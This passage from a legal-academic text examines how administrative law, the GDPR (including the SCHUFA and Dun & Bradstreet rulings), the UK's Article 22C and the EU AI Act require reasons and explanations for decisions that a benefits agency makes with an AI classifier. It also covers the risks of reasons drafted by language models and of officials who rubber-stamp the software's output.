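This evidence matters less when the law leaves the official no choice. If regulation 12 requires a certificate and there is none, the refusal may be correct whatever the classifier relied on. The evidence matters much more if the official may accept other proof in deserving cases, because the classifier may have influenced which claimants the official thought deserving. For public authorities, Górski's conclusion therefore holds for the letter the claimant receives, but not for everything the claimant or a court may need to see.

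### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Suppose the agency sends the score letter and notices the missing certificate only when preparing for the hearing. It now wants to tell the tribunal that the certificate was the real reason.

Courts are suspicious of reasons first given after a decision because an authority under challenge has an incentive to find reasons that fit its defence. According to Sales, UK courts are more willing to accept later evidence that explains a decision than new reasons for it. Parona expects the EU's Court of Justice to reject reasons that first appear during the proceedings, because the person affected needed them to decide whether to sue. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman think a US authority could not add human reasons at trial to support a program's decision.

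German law gives an authority more time to supply missing reasons, but only those it actually had when it decided. The benefits agency would find it hard to show that the certificate was among those reasons. A log entry with "letter not opened" and a confirmation after six seconds is good evidence that caseworker 17 never considered the certificate.

A Dutch court can give the authority time to repair its reasons. In Ms Tramp's case, Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink, the Dutch contributors to Zußner and Wang, expect that the court would still annul the refusal but could keep its legal effects in place, leaving her without a licence. In Austria, later reasons do not repair the original decision, but the administrative court has to decide the application itself and give its own reasons.

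Sales thinks that courts should be somewhat more open to reasons given after a decision when an authority uses an automated system, since such a system often can't give reasons immediately without slowing down. He still wants courts to examine those reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official can't explain why the system reached its result. The concession makes sense for a fact that the agency can recover from its records, but it would be harder to defend for legal grounds, because an official could have written "no certificate" on the day of the refusal without understanding the classifier.

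Courts have less reason to distrust a later replay of version 3.2 than an official's later account, because the appeal has not changed the model. But a replay does not make the score a legal ground for the refusal. If the agency now believes the certificate is decisive, the honest course is to withdraw the refusal, have an official read the file, and issue a new decision with a new right of appeal.

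### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can remove the delay by drafting a legal letter as soon as the classifier has produced its score. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025) describes how a predictive system could find the outcome of the most similar past cases and a generative system could write reasons for it. Overworked officials would then receive recommendations that are very easy to approve. The post cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that approving decisions without much thought can sometimes be justified, for example to reach tolerable quality at a tolerable cost. It then considers whether thinking is a duty that officials can't delegate.

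The duty to give reasons is the same whoever drafts them. Officials have long used templates and drafts by junior colleagues. An official who has read the file, decided the claim and checked every sentence can adopt a generated letter as his own. If he has done none of this, the letter's statement that "we did not count your part-time work against you" is fabricated, even if it fits regulation 15 well.

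Under US credit law, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific reasons that actually counted, and a low credit score is not a sufficient reason. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman think the same probably applies to government algorithms too. A model that drafts reasons from only the file and the outcome can only suggest reasons that might have counted.

An agency can test how much its generated reasons depend on the file by giving the drafting model the same claim twice, once with "refuse" as the outcome and once with "award", and asking officials to check both letters. If they find both equally convincing, neither letter is evidence that its outcome is right. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an article on their use in administrative decisions, treats legal reasoning by these models as an open challenge. It is therefore safest for the official to record the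 unmet condition and the supporting page of the file before the software drafts the letter from that record.

### The official who signs without understanding

A human signature does not prove that a human made the decision. Sales cites a case in which a UK home secretary acted unlawfully by serving as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He suggests that an official may lawfully use an automated recommendation if they exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and have considered all the relevant data. Caseworker 17 would fail the first and last conditions because he did not open the letter. If he also needed a manager's permission to overturn a refusal, his authority to change the outcome would be doubtful too.

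An official who does open the letter may still know nothing about the system whose advice he follows. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies an older English duty to this situation. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. A minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools, partly because teachers had threatened not to help with the selection. The House of Lords held that he had acted unlawfully. He had to ask himself the right question, whether the council was being unreasonable, and take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils well enough without the teachers.

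Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. This duty of inquiry matters most when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, because the UK's specific safeguards for automated decisions do not apply then.

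Later cases limit this duty by leaving it mainly to the authority to decide which inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information, so a claimant can't win just by naming a test that would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more the authority relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

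Huq's approach would be easier for courts to apply because it needs no new test, but it may also protect claimants less. An agency that had commissioned one accuracy study could probably show that it had made some inquiry, even if the study had not covered letters about failed attempts to work. Under closer review, the court could ask why the agency had left those letters out. The difference would matter little in the case of caseworker 17, because the agency could hardly claim that nobody needed to read the letter.

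*Tameside* does not require every caseworker to understand attention layers. The agency can test each version of the classifier once to find out how often it is wrong on incapacity claims, which kinds of letter it handles badly and whether it disadvantages particular groups. It then has to give caseworkers the results in a usable form, such as a warning that the model often misjudges letters about short periods of work. The caseworker can use these results to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. He still has to read the warehouse worker's letter and look for the certificate to find out whether she meets regulation 12.

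## Rights to an explanation in data protection law and the EU AI Act

The duty to give reasons concerns the agency's grounds for refusing the warehouse worker's claim. Two EU laws also entitle her to information about the software: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act. The information she can demand under either law depends largely on how much caseworker 17 contributed to the refusal.

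### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes it doubtful that a caseworker's confirmation is enough to avoid this rule.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what was behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) checked three conditions:

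1. There must be a decision. The term is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

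Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain a score that only prepared someone else's decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't have the information.

Unlike SCHUFA, the benefits agency both calculates the score and decides the claim, so it has all the information and the argument about a gap is weaker. But the three conditions don't depend on how many organisations are involved. If caseworkers confirm nearly every proposed refusal within seconds, the warehouse worker has a good argument that the score was the decision. She could also argue that a six-second confirmation adds no human judgement. The ruling sets no percentage, so the position is less clear for an agency whose caseworkers overturn one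 refusal in ten.

If the agency decides a claim by the score alone, the GDPR prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, even if the claimant never objects. The exceptions are that the decision is necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented, or that a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. The safeguards must include measures against errors and discrimination, and a right for the claimant to reach a human, state their view and challenge the decision. The warehouse worker's letter describes a back operation, which is health data. Without her explicit consent, the agency may base an automated decision on this data only under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

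### What the Court requires an explanation to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding introduction, and lawyers long disagreed about whether the regulation contained a right to one. The CJEU settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation".

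The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

The Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose the claimant's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the claimant could check the answer. The CJEU did not adopt these requirements. It held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. She must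 be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can state her view and contest the decision.

Under this standard, sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated. The agency would therefore fail to meet the standard if it sent the warehouse worker the model's 110 million weights, or if it told her that nobody can understand a transformer.

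A language model's plausible justification for the refusal would not meet the "actually applied" standard unless it described what the classifier did. An attribution map could also fail the standard if it assigned zero to a word that affected the decision, because this would mislead the claimant about how the agency used her data.

The Court also suggested that, for credit profiles, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say that one counterfactual is always enough. The phrase "how far" suggests several changes and their effects, and the Court left the assessment to the Austrian court.

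For a letter, the agency has to choose changes to facts about the person, not to the wording. It could write:

> The software used the whole text of your letter. It recommended refusal, with a score of 0.38. If your letter had not mentioned part-time work, the score would have been 0.53 and the software would have recommended an award. With a medical certificate, the score would have been 0.61.

These results come from running the stored model, so they are true of the model that scored her. They don't describe its general principles, and a strict court could also ask how the model usually scores letters that mention short periods of work. The agency could answer with the results for the 50 similar letters in its explanation card. Nobody can fully describe the principles in a transformer, so the agency bears the risk that a court finds its answer inadequate.

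The GDPR allows an organisation a month to answer a request, and two more months for complex or numerous ones. If the warehouse worker has one month to appeal, the explanation could arrive too late. The agency can avoid this by sending the explanation with the refusal.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

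A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. A software supplier therefore could not block the warehouse worker's request just by marking the model as confidential.

A judge who receives a transformer's weights would still need an expert to run the model on altered letters. The agency should secure access for such tests in its contract with the supplier, since a dispute over access could otherwise outlast the appeal.

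### When a caseworker really decides

If an official reads the letter, considers the evidence and reaches her own conclusion, the refusal is probably not an automated decision. The claimant then can't count on an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), which guarantees one "at least" for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

The warehouse worker still has the ordinary right of access to her personal data. The CJEU treats checking whether data are correct as part of this general right, not of the right to an explanation. It also holds that people can access a profile that a company has generated about them. She can therefore ask for the extracted text and the score of 0.38, even if an official reviewed them carefully. She could then discover a misread word or a missing page.

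The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would matter more to lenders than to a benefits agency, which decides under a statute rather than a contract. The proposal would also let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might try to use this against a claimant preparing an appeal, although contesting a decision is the main purpose the Court gave for Article 15(1)(h). The AI Omnibus did not enact these proposals, and the amended Act still leaves the GDPR's rights unaffected.

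### The UK's Article 22C

The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions by purely automated means if they have safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It does not specify how much the organisation must explain about the model. An agency that disclosed only the result would struggle to show that the person could contest it, but the wording leaves the agency more freedom over what to explain than the Court's standard in *Dun & Bradstreet* does.

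These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Caseworker 17 spent six seconds on the case and did not open the letter, which should not qualify as meaningful involvement. If he had read the letter for four minutes, Article 22C would probably not apply, even if he had then followed the recommendation because he trusted the score.

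UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The UK also has no equivalent of the AI Act's right to an explanation of decisions that officials make with the help of AI. A claimant would have to rely on the ordinary right of access to her data and on public law duties, such as the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover many of the cases in which an official makes a decision with the help of software. It gives a person a right to an explanation if:

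- a deployer, such as the benefits agency, made a decision about her on the basis of an AI system's output;
- the system is high-risk and appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, other than those in critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or similarly significantly affects her;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The affected person makes the request to the deployer, not to the company that built the system. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not require the decision to be solely automated. However, a recital describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. The article does not contain that word, but an agency could use it to argue that a recommendation was only one factor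 among several.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, so it covers the warehouse worker's claim. Ms Tramp's kiosk licence does not fit any of the listed uses. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, gives tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of bias in "other" systems, as distinct from high-risk ones. An applicant for a permit may therefore have to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law.

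Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the classifier's score is itself the decision, the GDPR takes precedence. Article 86 therefore matters most when an official makes a real decision but relies on the classifier.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" could refer to the facts and legal conditions that led the agency to refuse, or to the factors that most influenced the classifier. The first reading fits the wording better, because the deployer makes the decision and the Act mentions the AI system's role separately. If an official independently found that the certificate was missing, the agency could say so and add that the software had also recommended refusal, without having to explain the score.

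This separation does not hold when the official only confirmed the output. Caseworker 17 had no grounds of his own, so the only elements behind his decision were those behind the recommendation. To answer the warehouse worker honestly, the agency would have to tell her that the caseworker confirmed the refusal without opening her letter, and that the software would have recommended an award if she had not mentioned her part-time work. The agency would do better to decide the claim again.

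### What officials must be able to interpret

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the people who use a high-risk system, and their requirements apply before any claimant asks for an explanation. Article 13 requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, known limitations and human oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain an output.

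Article 14 requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. The officials responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to trust that output too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse it. The deployer has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

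Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 of the AI Act names an explanation method or requires providers to build readable models. For the benefits classifier, a warning about the kinds of letter it often misjudges would serve Article 13 better than highlighting words in colour without guidance. If Caseworker 17 confirmed refusals without reading them, he would not meet the purpose of Article 14 or his agency's needs, even with a perfect explanation on the screen.

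### Which rules apply when

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 86, subject to the two objections below |
| 2 December 2027 | For Annex III systems: classification as high-risk, logging, Articles 13 and 14, and the duties of providers and deployers |
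| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems already in use that providers intended for public authorities |

Mahale points out that, on these dates, the right to an explanation began 16 months before the logging and documentation requirements that could support one. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the provider to give the agency the information it would need to answer the warehouse worker. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also postponed, so she might not know she has a reason to ask. An agency can close both gaps by requiring the information in its contract with the provider and mentioning the software in its letters.

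In the official text, the 2030 deadline appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market or in use. A benefits classifier that first goes into service in 2028 must therefore comply from the start. The law firm Cooley describes the deadline more broadly, as applying to high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

An agency could reply to a request under Article 86 that no system is legally high-risk yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. According to the official text, the European Union postponed all of Article 6 for these systems except paragraph 5, which concerns Commission guidelines.

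This objection has good answers. Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which is not part of the postponed sections, so a court can identify the systems it covers without waiting for Article 6 to apply. The lawmakers amended Articles 77 and 95 but nothing in between, leaving Article 86 unchanged. Their stated reason for the delay was missing standards, which have little to do with telling a claimant what part software played in her case. They may have overlooked Article 86, but a court would need a stronger reason to treat a right already in force as having no effect.

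The new Article 111(2) poses a more serious problem. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules take effect, "this Regulation shall apply" to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, and Article 86 is part of the regulation. On a literal reading, the benefits agency would not have to give explanations under Article 86 until it significantly changed the classifier after 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2030 at the latest.

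This reading would, oddly, mean that Article 86 binds nobody at present, because every high-risk system in use today was in use before December 2027. The introduction to the Omnibus describes the transition period mainly as time for providers, who would otherwise have to redesign or certify their products, and answering a claimant requires neither redesign nor certification. However, the sentence with the 2030 date mentions deployers as well as providers, which suggests that the period covers deployers' duties too.

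The second objection is stronger because it rests on the wording of a binding article. A claimant such as the warehouse worker can reasonably invoke Article 86 now, but she should also cite Article 15 of the GDPR and the national duty to give reasons, neither of which depends on these dates.

Under the same paragraph, the agency may not have to start keeping logs until August 2030 if it keeps using version 3.2 without significant changes in its design. It is unclear whether retraining the classifier on new claims would count as such a change. An agency that waited until the deadline to start logging would have little evidence to defend the decisions it made before then.

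### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank explanation methods by how well they fit the Act. From 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, they chose the methods that appeared in at least ten surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then checked them against the literature and changed every one.

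They also decided which properties each article demands. For Article 86, an explanation should include only features that influenced the output, miss none that did, stay stable under small changes to the input and be short. Resistance to manipulation is a partial requirement. If $\lambda_s$ is the legal weight of property $s$ (1 if mandatory, 0.5 if partial) and $r_s$ is a method's rating divided by 5, its score in one category is

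$$w=\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s r_s}{\sum_s\lambda_s}$$

The overall score is the average of the categories. For example, the rule-finding method Anchors is rated 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is $(0.2+0.5\times0.6)/1.5=0.33$. The table applies the formula to six of the methods.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
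| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP scores) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (smallest set of features that must be present or absent) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (a search for several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76). LIME, which the Swedish employment service chose, scored lowest of the methods that qualified for Article 86. The order below SHAP means little, since four methods scored within 0.01 of each other.

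SHAP's lead depends on its perfect ratings for including only relevant features and missing none. These ratings are hard to accept for a transformer, given that SHAP misleadingly assigns zero to "evidence" in "no evidence". If SHAP received 3 instead of 5 for both properties, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but they kept the ratings fixed in this test.

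They describe their scores as indicators, not proof of compliance. Their mapping also depends on the legal assumption that Article 86 requires an explanation of the model's individual output. If the "main elements of the decision" are instead the official's factual and legal grounds, even a perfect SHAP score would not provide them.

Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could help providers and deployers meet some of the Act's transparency duties. A card would make an explanation under Article 86 clearer, but the agency would still have to add what the official did and which legal condition the claimant failed to meet.

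### The explanation each right calls for

None of these laws prescribes a technical method, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what would best serve each right for a transformer classifier.

| Right or duty | When it applies | What to provide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general access under Article 15 | The agency processes personal data | The extracted text and the score; no explanation of the model |
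| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision was solely automated, or the score largely determined it | A short account of the data and procedure, with measured effects of changing relevant facts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An official relied on a high-risk system from Annex III | The software's role and the official's grounds; measured effects too if the official mainly followed the output |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Officials use or oversee a high-risk system | Error rates, known weaknesses and guidance on reading the score |
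| UK, Article 22C | No human was meaningfully involved | Information about the decision, with measured effects if the person needs them to contest it |

Testing how the classifier's output changes when the input is edited suits these rights better than attribution scores do, because a claimant can understand the results and an expert can repeat the tests. The agency should choose edits that matter under the regulation and let the claimant propose others.

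The agency could answer much more easily with a readable model, because it could show the warehouse worker the whole calculation. With the transformer, the agency has to keep version 3.2 and its surrounding software for as long as she can request an explanation or appeal.
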